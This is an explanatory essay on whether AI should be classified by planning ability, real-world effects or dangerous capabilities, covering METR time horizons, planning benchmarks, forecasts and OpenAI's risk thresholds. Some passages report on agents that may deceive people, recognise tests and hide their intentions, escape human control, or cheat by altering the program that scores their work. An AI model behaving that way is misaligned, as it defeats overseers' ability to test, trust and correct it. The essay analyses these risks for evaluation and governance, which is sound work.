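| Thermostat | No | No | No |
| AlphaGo | No: Go brings little power | Yes | No: it models only the board |
| Self-driving car | No | Yes, for some cars | Probably not |
| GPT-3 writing a business plan | No | Writing the plan isn't enough | No sign of it |
| Ngo's planner for imaginary situations | Yes | No | It has the knowledge but doesn't use it for goals of its own |
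| The same planner, plus software that carries out its plans for the real world | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Carlsmith and Yudkowsky disagree about the last two rows. A system that only generates plans doesn't meet Carlsmith's second condition, because it doesn't use them to choose outputs that promote its objectives. Yudkowsky would say that the systems in the two rows are so similar that developers should treat both as dangerous.

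Carlsmith partly closes this gap by letting a combination of systems count as one planner. His example is a company that automates its chief executive's long-term planning. One system predicts how a plan would affect earnings, and another generates plans that should score well on that prediction. A third predicts whether a panel of human judges would consider the plan legal and ethical, and a fourth divides it into tasks for other systems. Together these systems plan how to raise the company's earnings, although none of them individually has that aim.

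A system doesn't need robot arms or internet access to meet the second condition. Carlsmith says a system that can only answer questions could count, provided it plans its answers in pursuit of an objective. But he says it may be hard to tell whether a system is doing this, so two analysts could apply his definition correctly and still disagree about whether a chatbot qualifies.

### Long-term planning agents

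Some researchers want the law to treat planning as the decisive property. *Regulating advanced artificial agents* (Cohen, Kolt and colleagues, *Science*, 2024) proposes banning developers from building sufficiently capable "long-term planning agents" and strictly controlling the resources needed to build them. Its co-authors include Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, two of the best-known AI researchers.

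Cohen and colleagues start with reinforcement learning agents, which may have an incentive to deceive people and escape human control. An agent that seeks reward over many years can get more of it if nobody can interrupt it. They argue that the same incentive applies to long-term planning agents in general. The length of the plan matters because people have many more chances to interfere with a ten-year project than with a ten-second one.

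They also argue that testing is unlikely to reveal these tendencies in a sufficiently capable agent. For example, suppose 20% of agents are dangerous and safe agents always pass the test. If the test catches 90% of dangerous agents, an agent that passes has only a 2.4% chance of being dangerous. But if dangerous agents usually recognise the test and behave well, so that it catches only 5% of them, an agent that passes still has a 19% chance of being dangerous, and passing is almost no evidence of safety.

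This is why the rule applies to building such an agent, not just to releasing it. The argument is strongest for agents that can recognise a test and hide their intentions, and weaker for those that plan well but can do neither. It would also be weaker if researchers could reliably read an agent's plans from its internal activity. Enforcing the rule also requires deciding how capable a "sufficiently capable" agent is.

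Controlling resources has an advantage over banning finished agents. Someone could turn a powerful planner into an agent in an afternoon, after inspectors had left, but training the planner may take a great deal of computing power, which is harder to hide.

### Do long tasks require wanting?

Ngo's planner is possible only if a system can be very good at planning without having goals of its own. In *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things*, Nate Soares, writing as So8res (2023), argued that planning skill and goals tend to come together. At the time, AI was bad at long tasks, such as large engineering projects or writing a series of novels with lots of foreshadowing, and it didn't seem to want much. Soares thought these were more or less the same fact, though he acknowledged that AI already did well at chess, which is a fairly long task.

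Soares meant "want" in a behavioural sense. A system wants an outcome if it brings that outcome about from many starting points and despite many obstacles, whatever is happening inside it. Nobody would say that an ordinary blender wants to blend apples, but people might start to say so of a blender that spat out oranges, crawled to the pantry, loaded itself with apples and plugged itself in. Long tasks in the real world are full of surprises, so a system that succeeds at them must be able to overcome an obstacle and then return to its original aim.

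Soares called his own point "almost tautological", and critics objected to it for that reason. A person could ask a language model how to achieve something, tell it about each new obstacle and connect its answers to equipment that can act. This combination wants things in Soares's sense. The model on its own doesn't, because it will work just as well towards a different aim if the request changes. Critics compared the model to an employee who thinks only about today's work while a manager looks after the long-term aims. They said arguments about AI risk depend on a different kind of wanting.

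Defenders of the post replied that a system like this might be very safe but would still want things. One said that language models already wanted things to some degree, given suitable training, prompts and a harness. Another reader accepted the argument for planning tasks, where unexpected events keep interfering, but doubted it for design tasks. An engineer can design a very complicated bridge without responding to any surprises, so a system might be excellent at design without the persistence Soares described.

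One critic gave a 70% chance that by December 2025 AI would be able to write novels that judges preferred to random ones from an American bookshop at least half the time. He was 85% confident that, if AI could do this, a system as tool-like as GPT-4 could do it. He expected most real-world agency to come from the harness, which would prompt the model to plan, criticise the plan, carry it out and review the results. A defender objected that nobody knew how to measure "tool-like", and that this was nearly the whole disagreement.

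Later evidence is only suggestive. *Precursors, Proxies, and Predictive Models for Long-Horizon Tasks* (2025) starts from the hypothesis that agents need persistence, dexterity and adaptability to do well on long tasks. Scores on a simple test of adaptability, based on developmental psychology, correlated at 0.95 with scores on SWE-bench, which asks AI agents to fix faults in real software. Three other simple tests had correlations above 0.8.

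Adaptability is close to what Soares means by wanting, so these results fit his view. But they are preliminary, and scores would also rise together if newer models were better at everything. The results don't show whether an agent that adapts to a software fault would resist a person who changed its instructions, which is the behaviour that worries his critics.

### The planning overhang

If AI can plan well without having goals, developers might build planners and hold back agents for safety. The "planning overhang" argument is that this could backfire, because the first AI with dangerous goals could use the stock of excellent planners that already exists. The name comes from "hardware overhang", in which a large stock of computing power already exists when somebody invents software that can make dangerous use of it.

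If AI systems that plan well already exist, even a rather stupid agent can ask one what to do next. This weakens the earlier hope that the first goal-seeking AIs would be bad at planning and have no more influence than an ordinary person, which would have given people some time to learn how to deal with them.

Suppose people have a planning ability of 10 and a new agent has 3. A planner with an ability of 9 doesn't help people, who already plan better, but it raises the agent to 9. Improving the planner to 12 helps both. Most of the agent's gain therefore comes from planners slightly worse than people, which look harmless. The same reasoning counts against some safety research, because making planners more reliable would also make them more useful to a later agent.

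One could conclude that agents are the dangerous part and governments should restrict them. Some people have used the argument to support nearly the opposite conclusion, that since others will build agents anyway, it would be better to speed up work on agents and slow down work on planners, so that the first agents are weak. This advice is risky because a weak agent can still do damage and its developers will want to improve it.

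The argument is partly out of date because developers soon turned language models into agents instead of leaving them as separate planners. It is most convincing as an objection to a long ban on agents that does not restrict planners. The planners would keep improving during the ban, so the first person to break it would get a much more capable agent. But people could also use those planners to prepare during the ban, and the numbers above don't include this.

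### Planning about what?

A chess engine plans very well, but only about chess. A classification based on planning ability alone would still put it among the most dangerous systems. Carlsmith excludes it by requiring strategic awareness, and Yudkowsky's remark about learning new domains would exclude it too.

Both answers bring back some of the breadth the proposal was meant to avoid. To plan a company takeover, a system has to know about law, money and people. This is still less breadth than most definitions of AGI require, since the system needn't be able to compose music or diagnose a rash. A system's planning skill may also vary between real-world tasks. For example, it might plan a cyber attack well and a political campaign badly, and a single planning score would hide the difference just as an overall intelligence score does.

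It can also be hard to say whether a system is planning at all. Yudkowsky thought that a cat catching a mouse probably does rather little explicit searching. Instead, each past success or failure has adjusted many small parts of its brain, which together point it towards the mouse. Ngo gave the example of a poem, which can be highly polished even if its writer thought only a few words ahead. AlphaStar, DeepMind's StarCraft program, carried out complex strategies over long games, but Carlsmith considered it an open question whether it represented the long-term consequences of its actions.

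AlphaStar would count as a good planner if judged by its results, but might not if judged by its internal workings. Results matter more to a potential victim, because a harmful strategy does the same damage whether the system planned it or produced it as a learned response. The internal workings matter more for predicting what the system will do in new situations, since learned responses are likely to fail where a general search would still work.

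A system that plans poorly can still be dangerous. A biological design tool may do no real-world planning, but a malicious expert who uses it can do the planning.

The biggest practical difficulty is that people want AI to plan. Making profitable products, running experiments and pursuing political or military aims all seem to require planning. People could reduce the risk by doing the planning themselves and leaving the rest to AI, but Carlsmith warns that this would make AI much less useful.

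Carlsmith is cautious about how much planning these tasks need. In his view, arguments that AI will need some ability because humans use it for the same task have a poor record. In 2021, it wasn't clear that language models used high-level planning to write complex code, and self-driving cars had little broad understanding of the world, though one might have expected those tasks to require these abilities. He says he would find it a substantial comfort if planning agents turned out not to be uniquely useful. A limit on planning ability probably wouldn't make a translation service worse, but it could rule out an AI that runs a laboratory.

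## How can planning ability be measured?

Limiting planning ability requires measuring it first. The best-known measures are based on the length of the tasks a system can complete. Length is fairly easy to record, but completing a long task takes memory, reliability and technical skill as well as planning. Researchers have also tested planning more directly, by giving systems puzzles in which a short-sighted move causes problems later and by looking inside models for signs that they select later steps in advance.

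### Grading by the expert's time

*Clarifying and predicting AGI* (Ngo, 2023) replaces the yes-or-no question of whether a system is AGI with a scale. A system counts as a "t-AGI" if it outperforms most experts at most cognitive tasks when each expert has time t per task. The time limit applies only to the experts, so the AI can take longer.

| t | Tasks on which the system would have to beat most experts |
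|---|---|
| 1 second | Recognising objects, judging whether a sentence is grammatical |
| 1 minute | Answering questions about a short text, looking up a fact |
| 1 hour | Sitting an exam, diagnosing a patient, writing a short article |
| 1 day | Negotiating a business deal, developing a new app |
| 1 month | Founding a startup, writing an operating system |
| 1 year | Basically everything |

People who disagree about whether a system is AGI can use the scale to measure how far it has got. In 2023, Ngo thought existing systems were 1-second AGIs and close to being 1-minute AGIs. The scale also extends beyond a single expert to groups, so that a (t, n)-AGI beats any group of n people working together for time t. Ngo typically thinks of superintelligence as a (1 year, 8 billion)-AGI.

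Ngo chose time because he thinks staying coherent over a long task is very hard, even for people. Longer tasks also take a language model further from the situations in its training data. Developers get less practice data for long tasks, since each attempt takes more computation and time.

Ngo treated this kind of coherence as separate from the ability to write a good plan. He made the controversial prediction that, by the end of 2025, neural networks would more likely than not beat any human at writing effective multi-step plans across many fields. He expected the best people to remain better at pursuing a plan over several days. He added that a written plan is of limited use, because the best plan is often "try X, see what happens, iterate".

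One reader objected that what people do during a task matters more than how long it takes. Summarising a 10,000-page book and designing a new kind of lidar (a laser distance sensor) might each take a month. The reader thought language models could soon write the summary but would never design the lidar, because the engineer spends that month building concepts that exist nowhere on the internet. Ngo agreed that AI wouldn't master all one-month tasks at once, but he expected the gaps to be smaller than people who didn't use his framework would think.

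A person can summarise a very long book chapter by chapter with hardly any plan, which is a serious objection to using t as a measure of planning. Ngo also didn't list the "cognitive tasks" he had in mind, so somebody would have to choose them before t-AGI could be used as a test.

### METR's time horizon

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has turned a similar idea into a measurement, mostly using software tasks. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced its 50% time horizon, the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that a model completes half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* sets out the method:

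1. METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity to do each task as quickly as they can. The task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times, so times of 1 hour and 4 hours give a length of 2 hours. Some tasks have no reliable human times, and METR uses estimates for those.
2. It puts the model in a harness and runs it six times on each task, then checks the results for cheating.
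3. It fits a logistic curve, which is S-shaped, to predict the chance of success from the logarithm of the task's length. Because of the logarithm, going from 1 hour to 2 counts as the same increase in difficulty as going from 10 hours to 20.
4. It reads off the length at which the curve passes through 50% or 80%.

METR counts a task as long only if it is a single coherent piece of work. It would count 1,000 one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times, because 1,000 people could each solve one. Its typical multi-hour task is more like debugging a complicated system, where each repair reveals new problems that make sense only to someone who knows what has already been tried.

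The horizon is based on how long tasks take human professionals who come to them with little background. METR compares a two-hour task to what a new hire or a freelance contractor could do in two hours, so the horizon doesn't reflect the time an experienced employee would need. It also doesn't measure how long a model works, since AI agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

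#### A worked curve

The curve is easiest to calculate with odds, meaning the chance of success divided by the chance of failure:

odds of success = (H ÷ t)^b

H is the 50% horizon, t is the length of the task, and b is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. On METR's original suite, Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes (289 minutes), which AXRP's *47 - David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026) rounds to 4 hours 50. Its 80% horizon was 27 minutes. An 80% success rate means odds of 4, so (289 ÷ 27)^b = 4, and b is about 0.585.

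The odds of success on a one-hour task are (289 ÷ 60)^0.585, or about 2.5, which is a 71% chance. Each doubling of the task's length divides the odds by 1.5.

For GPT-5, tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, quotes METR's horizons as 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% and 25 minutes at 80%. The same calculation for both models gives:

| Length of task | GPT-5 | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 minutes | 97% | 95% |
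| 27 minutes | 79% | 80% |
| 1 hour | 66% | 71% |
| 4 hours 49 minutes | 35% | 50% |
| 8 hours | 26% | 43% |

Opus 4.5's 50% horizon was about twice as long as GPT-5's, but its 80% horizon was only two minutes longer. How much Opus 4.5 improved on GPT-5 therefore depends on how many failures a user can tolerate. Extending Opus 4.5's curve to a 99% success rate would give a horizon of about seven seconds. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons because METR would need many more very short tasks to measure them, and a few broken tasks could distort the result.

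A model's success rate can also vary between tasks of similar length, so a 50% horizon doesn't mean that the model has a 50% chance of completing each task of that length. METR looked at GPT-5's results on tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and 3 hours. The model always succeeded at about a third of them, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

The figures for short tasks are less reliable than the neat curve suggests. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 228 tasks and 26 AIs without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time humans take. Difficulty hardly rose between 2 and 30 minutes, but the assumption held fairly well elsewhere. Extending a model's horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are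 tenfold increases.

### The latest horizons

Horizons became much harder to measure in 2026, because the best models could do most of METR's tasks. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, reports a 50% horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, explains that the suite had few very long tasks and that the times humans need to complete them were more often guesses. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

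Cheating makes the estimates even less certain. For example, an agent might alter the program that scores its work instead of doing the task. METR gave three values for GPT-5.6 Sol's horizon, depending on how it scored cheating. Suppose a model completes four of ten long tasks honestly, cheats on three and fails three. Its success rate is 40% if cheating counts as failure, 70% if it counts as success, and 57% if the evaluator excludes the runs with cheating. The 50% horizon is therefore shorter than these tasks under the first rule and longer under the other two.

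On 20 November 2026, METR published a major update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues), which added much longer tasks and some open-ended ones. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report by The Information that recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. These figures are second-hand but fit the earlier trend of doubling about every four months.

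The models did worse when the work required judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review, describes two such tasks. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, none of which METR's staff considered useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments less well than people did. Automatic tests can score code during training, but no such test exists for whether a research direction is good.

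#### Horizons at work

Success rates inside AI companies are much lower than the benchmark would suggest. The Russian technology site iXBT summarises OpenAI's figures for the coding agents used by its own researchers in *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). The agents completed 46% of tasks that would take a person 2 to 4 hours, up from 23% in March, and 35% of those that would take 4 to 8 hours, up from 13%. A METR-style curve fitted to the two latest figures gives a success rate of 50% for tasks of a little over two hours and 80% for tasks of about 16 minutes.

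The essay *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* also estimates OpenAI's 80% horizon at 16 minutes, after adjusting for ambiguous or impossible requests and faulty tools, and Google's at about nine minutes. By its calculation, horizons extrapolated from METR's benchmark are 33 times too long for OpenAI and 41 times too long for Google.

Part of that gap comes from whose speed is used to measure task length. An expert who already knows the project might work up to ten times as fast as METR's professionals, so a task that METR would rate at five hours might take an insider only half an hour. Even after dividing by ten, the benchmark estimates would still be three or four times too long. The essay attributes this remaining difference to the messiness of real work. That is plausible, but some of the difference may arise because the essay's benchmark figures are extrapolated from a general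 capability index.

At OpenAI, agents' success rates varied widely by type of task. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a model's training and 72% of technical questions, but only 29% of tasks that involved building training and test environments and 25% of those that involved writing code to run and serve models. OpenAI warns that its researchers may have changed which tasks they delegate as the agents improved, so the rise since March may not be due to better models alone.

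Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports a similar shortfall in six models tested on Epoch AI's own work. None of them, including the two at the top of Epoch's capability index, met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

### Puzzles that require a plan

In a more direct test, a model is given a starting situation, a goal and a list of permitted actions, and must produce a complete plan. A program then checks whether the plan works. PlanBench, which Karthik Valmeekam and colleagues introduced in 2022, does this largely with Blocksworld, a puzzle about stacking blocks.

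Suppose block C is on top of block A, block B is beside them on the table, and the goal is a tower with A on B and B on C. The best plan starts by moving C to the table, although this doesn't achieve any part of the goal. Putting B on C first would achieve part of it, but A would then be at the bottom of the pile and the solver would have to take B off again. A solver that takes whichever step looks best at the moment will tend to make this mistake.

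GPT-4 solved only about a third of the standard Blocksworld problems. It solved almost none of the problems in a disguised version, which replaces words such as "stack" with unrelated ones but keeps the same logic. This suggests it relied heavily on having seen similar descriptions before.

Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, did far better. In *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (2024), Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati found that OpenAI's o1-preview solved 97.8% of the standard problems and 52.8% of the disguised ones. It solved only 23.6% of larger problems that needed 20 to 40 steps.

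A year later, in *The 2025 Planning Performance of Frontier Large Language Models*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp tested GPT-5 on problems from an international planning competition. It solved about as many as LAMA, a conventional planning program. Disguising the words in the problems still hurt its results, but less than it had for earlier models. The results show how quickly this weakness shrank, but all of these models are now old, so they reveal little about the best models of late 2026.

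These puzzles isolate planning better than a software task does, because the model gets no feedback until its plan is complete. But they leave out much of what makes planning hard in practice, since the model is given every relevant fact, each action has a predictable result, and no opponent interferes. A weak model with access to LAMA would pass many of these tests without being any better at planning a business or a political campaign.

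### Looking for a plan inside the model

Neither kind of test shows whether a model internally represented a later step when it produced an earlier one. Interpretability research, which studies a model's internal activity, can sometimes show this.

The clearest example of planning in a language model comes from Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey and colleagues, 2025). The researchers gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the first line of a rhyming couplet, which ended in "grab it", and had it write the second. Before the model began the second line, its internal activity already represented the word "rabbit", and the finished line ended with that word. When the researchers suppressed this activity, the line ended in "habit" instead. When they inserted a representation of "green", the model wrote a line that led up to "green".

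Changing the stored word altered the line that led up to it, so the model was using that word to decide what to write, which a probe alone couldn't have shown.

In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024), Jenner, Kapur and colleagues found something similar in the network inside the chess program Leela Chess Zero, which they studied without its usual search. In positions where Leela found a single best line of play, a simple probe could predict the best move two turns ahead with 92% accuracy. Altering the network's activity on the square where that later move would land made its choice of immediate move much worse.

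The experiments show that networks can learn to look ahead without anyone programming them to. But a few words and two chess turns are very short plans, and the experiments don't show how far a large model looks ahead on a week-long task. Agents also write notes and plans as they work, so much of their planning may be in that text, and a researcher who examined the model at a single moment would miss it.

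### Why the measures can disagree

A model's time horizon can grow even if it gets no better at planning. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) observes that agents often seem to struggle more with stringing actions together than with the skills or knowledge needed for single steps. If a task has 100 steps and a mistake at any of them ruins it, an agent that gets each step right 99% of the time will finish 37% of such tasks. If its accuracy per step rises to 99.9%, it will finish 90% of them. The longest task it can finish half the time will grow from about 69 steps to 693, although it may look no further ahead than before.

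Agents can also recover from mistakes, which further reduces their need to plan. An agent repairing a program can change a line, run the tests, read the next error and repeat this for hours. It has to remember what it has tried and choose a sensible next edit, but it may never need to plan more than a few edits ahead. METR's own example of a typical long task is debugging in which each repair reveals new problems, and nobody could fully plan such a task in advance.

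Conversely, a model might write an excellent plan for moving a company's data to a new system, then fail because it mistypes a file name on the second day. It would fail on METR's measure but get full marks on a test of written plans. Ngo's two predictions for 2025 allowed for AI to be better than people at writing plans but worse at pursuing them.

Evaluators could test planning separately from execution by having competent people carry out the model's plans and having the model carry out plans written by experts. If the model did badly only when it had to write the plan, planning would be its weak point. People would have to follow the model's plans exactly as written, because anyone who fixed a bad plan would make the model look better at planning than it was.

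Even a perfect measure of planning in software might not predict how well a system can strategise among people, which is the kind of planning that makes power-seeking possible. METR's tasks are self-contained, with clear instructions and automatic scoring. In a negotiation or a struggle for control of a company, other people hide what they know and change their behaviour in response to what the system does. Mistakes are also harder to undo than in software, where a program that fails a test can be run again. Somebody who notices an attempt at deception will be on guard against the next one.

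METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and that they scored substantially lower when it judged their work as a whole instead of scoring it automatically. It expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to range over several orders of magnitude. If a model's horizon were 40 hours in software and a hundredth of that in strategy, its strategic horizon would be 24 minutes. The real ratio could be much larger or smaller, and it might change quickly if developers found a way to train models on strategic work.

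## What if systems are classified by their effects or by specific dangerous abilities?

People mostly measure generality or planning to predict something else, such as whether a system will transform the economy or help someone build a weapon. Some researchers and companies classify AI by these outcomes directly. One way is to judge how much a system changes the world, whatever its design. Another is to list serious harms and assess whether the system could help cause them.

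### Transformative AI

The best-known category based on effects is "transformative AI", which Karnofsky (2016) defined in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* as AI that brings about a change at least comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. He was choosing causes for the Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-making organisation, and wanted a category that reflected how many people AI would affect and how deeply.

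The definition doesn't require an AI to have a broad range of abilities. An AI that greatly sped up one important science could count even if it were poor at everything else, and a system that made mass surveillance cheap might also count. Karnofsky therefore considered the term less restrictive than "AGI" or "superintelligence". He also compared it with "high-level machine intelligence", a term from surveys of experts, which he took to mean AI that can carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical person.

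Muehlhauser reports in *What Open Philanthropy Means by “Transformative AI”* that most people misunderstand the definition by imagining too small a change, perhaps because they have heard so much about a "4th industrial revolution", which usually means something far more modest. He charted six measures of human empowerment and well-being across recorded history, and they changed much more after the industrial revolution than around the Black Death, the Scientific Revolution or the two world wars.

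It is still unclear how anyone would recognise such a change. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) objects that it is far from obvious what it would mean for advances in AI to cause change on this scale. Karnofsky had tried to help by giving a more detailed definition, which AI can meet in any of three ways:

- It can do everything human scientists would do, unaided, to develop a technology that drives such a transition.
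- It can do the tasks that made up most full-time jobs in 2016, or that earned over half the world's wages, unaided and at a cost similar to that of human workers.
- It is itself the technology that drives the transition, as advanced surveillance or autonomous weapons might be.

The condition about jobs is a test of ability. Suppose AI could do work that earns 60% of the world's wages, but employers used it for only 5% of that work. It would meet the condition while doing 3% of the world's paid work, which is too little to call a revolution. Karnofsky accepted that neither of his definitions strictly implies the other.

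A system's effects depend on how widely people use it as well as on what it can do, so its class could change because of a law, a strike or a fall in price. Effects also take time to appear. Nobody in 1780 could have shown how large the industrial revolution would be, and a regulator who waited for that kind of evidence about AI would act decades too late.

Smaller effects, such as revenue, are easier to track. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, finds that the leading AI developer's annualised revenue has so far grown tenfold for every 15 points on Epoch AI's capability index. But revenue also depends on the company's profit margins and how much computing power it uses to serve customers, so it is only a rough guide to what the models can do.

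### How the definition moves the forecast

The AI Futures Project forecasts a milestone that combines ability with effect. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) says AI becomes an "automated coder" when an AGI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. The company doesn't have to lay anyone off, so the milestone could come before any visible effect on jobs. But the company's choice would depend on everything that makes an AI useful at work, including its cost and reliability.

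Other forecasters ask about much broader systems. Metaculus, a public forecasting website, has separate questions on "weakly general" AI and the "first general" AI system. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart et al., 2024) reports the results of a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers by the research project AI Impacts. In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute questioned a panel of experts and a group of superforecasters, people with unusually good forecasting records, for *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026).

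| Forecast | What the system must do | Median date | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, weakly general AI | Pass a Turing test, a test of ambiguous pronouns and a school mathematics exam, and learn the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* | August 2028 (as of July 2026) | Somebody must test the system and announce it publicly |
| Metaculus, first general AI | Pass a harder two-hour Turing test, assemble a model car, and score highly on tests of knowledge and programming | October 2032 (as of July 2026) | The same |
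| AI Impacts, high-level machine intelligence | Do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, unaided | 2047 | Science continues without major disruption |
| AI Impacts, full automation of labour | Do any occupation better and more cheaply than human workers | 2116 | The same |
| Forecasting Research Institute, AGI | Outperform the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2050 for experts, 2047 for superforecasters | AGI arrives before 2100, which the expert panel considers 80% likely |
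| AI Futures Project, automated coder | Be worth more to an AGI company than all its human software engineers | Mid-2028 (Daniel Kokotajlo, April 2026) | Progress is as fast as technically feasible |

The wording alone can move a forecast by decades. AI Impacts asked about "tasks" and "occupations" in the same survey, and the median dates were 69 years apart. An occupation is made up of tasks, so machines that could do every task better and more cheaply could presumably do every occupation too. The researchers surveyed are unlikely to have had a reason to expect a 69-year gap, so at least one of these dates is a poor guide to when AI will be able to do the work.

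"High-level machine intelligence" also has more than one definition. The one Karnofsky quoted requires AI to match a typical person in most professions, while the AI Impacts definition requires it to beat human workers at every task. Someone comparing surveys that used different definitions might mistake the difference in wording for a change in experts' views about progress.

A forecast's conditions also matter. If the chance of AGI before 2100 is 80%, and the median date is 2050 if it does arrive by then, the overall chance of AGI by 2050 is about 40%. A headline that gave 2050 as the experts' median would overstate their confidence. The automated coder forecast has a different condition: the AI Futures Project said in August 2026 that its dates assume nothing, such as government intervention, slows AI down. A long pause would delay the Metaculus milestones, but it wouldn't show that the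 automated coder forecast was wrong.

### Disagreements about words and about progress

One way to separate the two kinds of disagreement is to give everyone the same definition and ask for their dates again. If the dates converge, the disagreement was about words. Nobody can do this with the AGI claims of September 2026 because they came without definitions.

Forecasts of when the automated coder will arrive differ widely even when its definition is fixed. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) notes that changing one of 33 parameters in the AI Futures Project's model could move the date from 2028 to 2049. The parameter describes whether time horizons grow faster than exponentially. People who disagree about it expect AI to improve at different rates but mean the same thing by "automated coder".

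The AI Futures Project has since added a method that depends less on this parameter. It estimates how many times faster AI makes software engineers at AI companies, which it calls coding uplift, and assumes that the uplift minus one grows exponentially. The time left until the automated coder is then:

months = doubling time × log₂((target uplift − 1) ÷ (present uplift − 1))

Kokotajlo, one of the forecasters, puts the present uplift at 2, the doubling time at 5 months and the target at 20. The table shows how much the answer changes with other figures his group discusses.

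| Assumptions | Present uplift | Doubling time | Target uplift | Months left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo's estimates | 2 | 5 months | 20 | 21 |
| Target from the full model | 2 | 5 months | 32 | 25 |
| Top of the range in a METR study | 1.2 | 5 months | 20 | 33 |
| Anthropic employees' estimates, adjusted for an unusually strong model | 4 | 3.5 months | 20 | 9 |

These assumptions give dates from mid-2027 to mid-2029, counting from August 2026. Nearly all of the difference comes from how useful AI is to engineers now and how quickly that is changing. Both data sources have problems. METR thought its figure was too low, because people who expected AI to help them were less likely to join the study. Kokotajlo's group suspects that Anthropic's employees overestimate how much AI speeds them up.

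The group also extrapolated from time horizons and from revenue, and all three methods gave similar dates. This made Kokotajlo somewhat more confident, but it is a fairly weak reason for confidence because the same few people chose the parameters for every method. They tried not to look at the results first but acknowledge that they may have been subconsciously biased. Kokotajlo's colleague Brendan Halstead thought their model was too confident and lowered its 70% chance of an automated coder by January 2030 to 60%.

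A person could expect both an automated coder in 2028 and AGI in 2050, since the first only has to write software and the second has to outperform nearly all professionals. But Halstead thinks it quite unlikely that more than five years would separate an automated coder from AI that matches top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Such an AI would probably also meet the Forecasting Research Institute's definition of AGI. He and the institute's median expert therefore seem to disagree about how fast AI will progress, and they would still disagree if they used the same definition of AGI.

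### Thresholds for dangerous abilities

AI developers use narrower categories in their safety policies. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is concerned with severe harm, meaning harm that kills or gravely injures thousands of people or costs the economy hundreds of billions of dollars. It sets two thresholds, High and Critical, for each of three kinds of ability:

| Ability | High | Critical |
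|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical | Gives people with basic technical training meaningful help to create known threats, beyond what tools available in 2021 offered | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or carries out the whole process of making a biological threat without human intervention |
| Cybersecurity | Automates whole attacks on reasonably well-protected targets, or the discovery and exploitation of useful flaws | Finds and exploits unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems without human intervention, or carries out new kinds of attack from a broad goal alone |
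| AI self-improvement | Helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher an excellent mid-career research engineer in 2024 | Fully automates AI research |

A model that reaches the High level needs safeguards before release. The Critical level indicates a new kind of threat, and at that level OpenAI requires safeguards during development, even if it doesn't plan to release the model. In the 2025 framework, OpenAI said it would halt development of such a model until it had specified adequate safeguards.

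The highest cybersecurity rating OpenAI gave its models rose from High to Critical in seven months. In February 2026, OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High, its first launch with that rating. The *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) gave Sol the same rating in July. On 3 September, the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) rated Astra Critical on the grounds that, with the right tools and access, it could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

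A model rated High can greatly increase the number of attacks, because attackers no longer need a skilled person for each one. At Critical, good security also protects much less, because the model can find flaws that the software's makers don't know about.

The dates don't reliably show how quickly the models improved. OpenAI applied the February High rating as a precaution, so GPT-5.3-Codex may not have reached that level. It had taken a similar precaution in biology, treating the reasoning version of GPT-5 as High without definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe harm. A High rating can therefore mean either that a model has the ability or that OpenAI was being cautious.

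Models with the same rating can also differ considerably. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026) describes an internal OpenAI test based on recent flaws in the Chrome browser and its V8 engine. GPT-6.2 Astra ran code of its choice in 53.5% of attempts, compared with 31.5% for GPT-6 Astra, though both are rated Critical. Even a Critical rating doesn't mean that a model can break into every target. In a separate evaluation by the security firm Irregular, no model broke into a fully protected target, and the 15 hardest challenges remained unsolved.

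The ratings don't depend on how broad a system's abilities are. Business Today's *An AI model that can hack?* reports that OpenAI also rates GPT-6 Cyber, a model specialised for security work, as Critical. Researchers used it to find 81 previously unknown, high-severity flaws in the Firefox browser. Classifying systems as narrow or general might separate it from the more versatile Astra, but someone protecting a hospital's computers has reason to worry about both.

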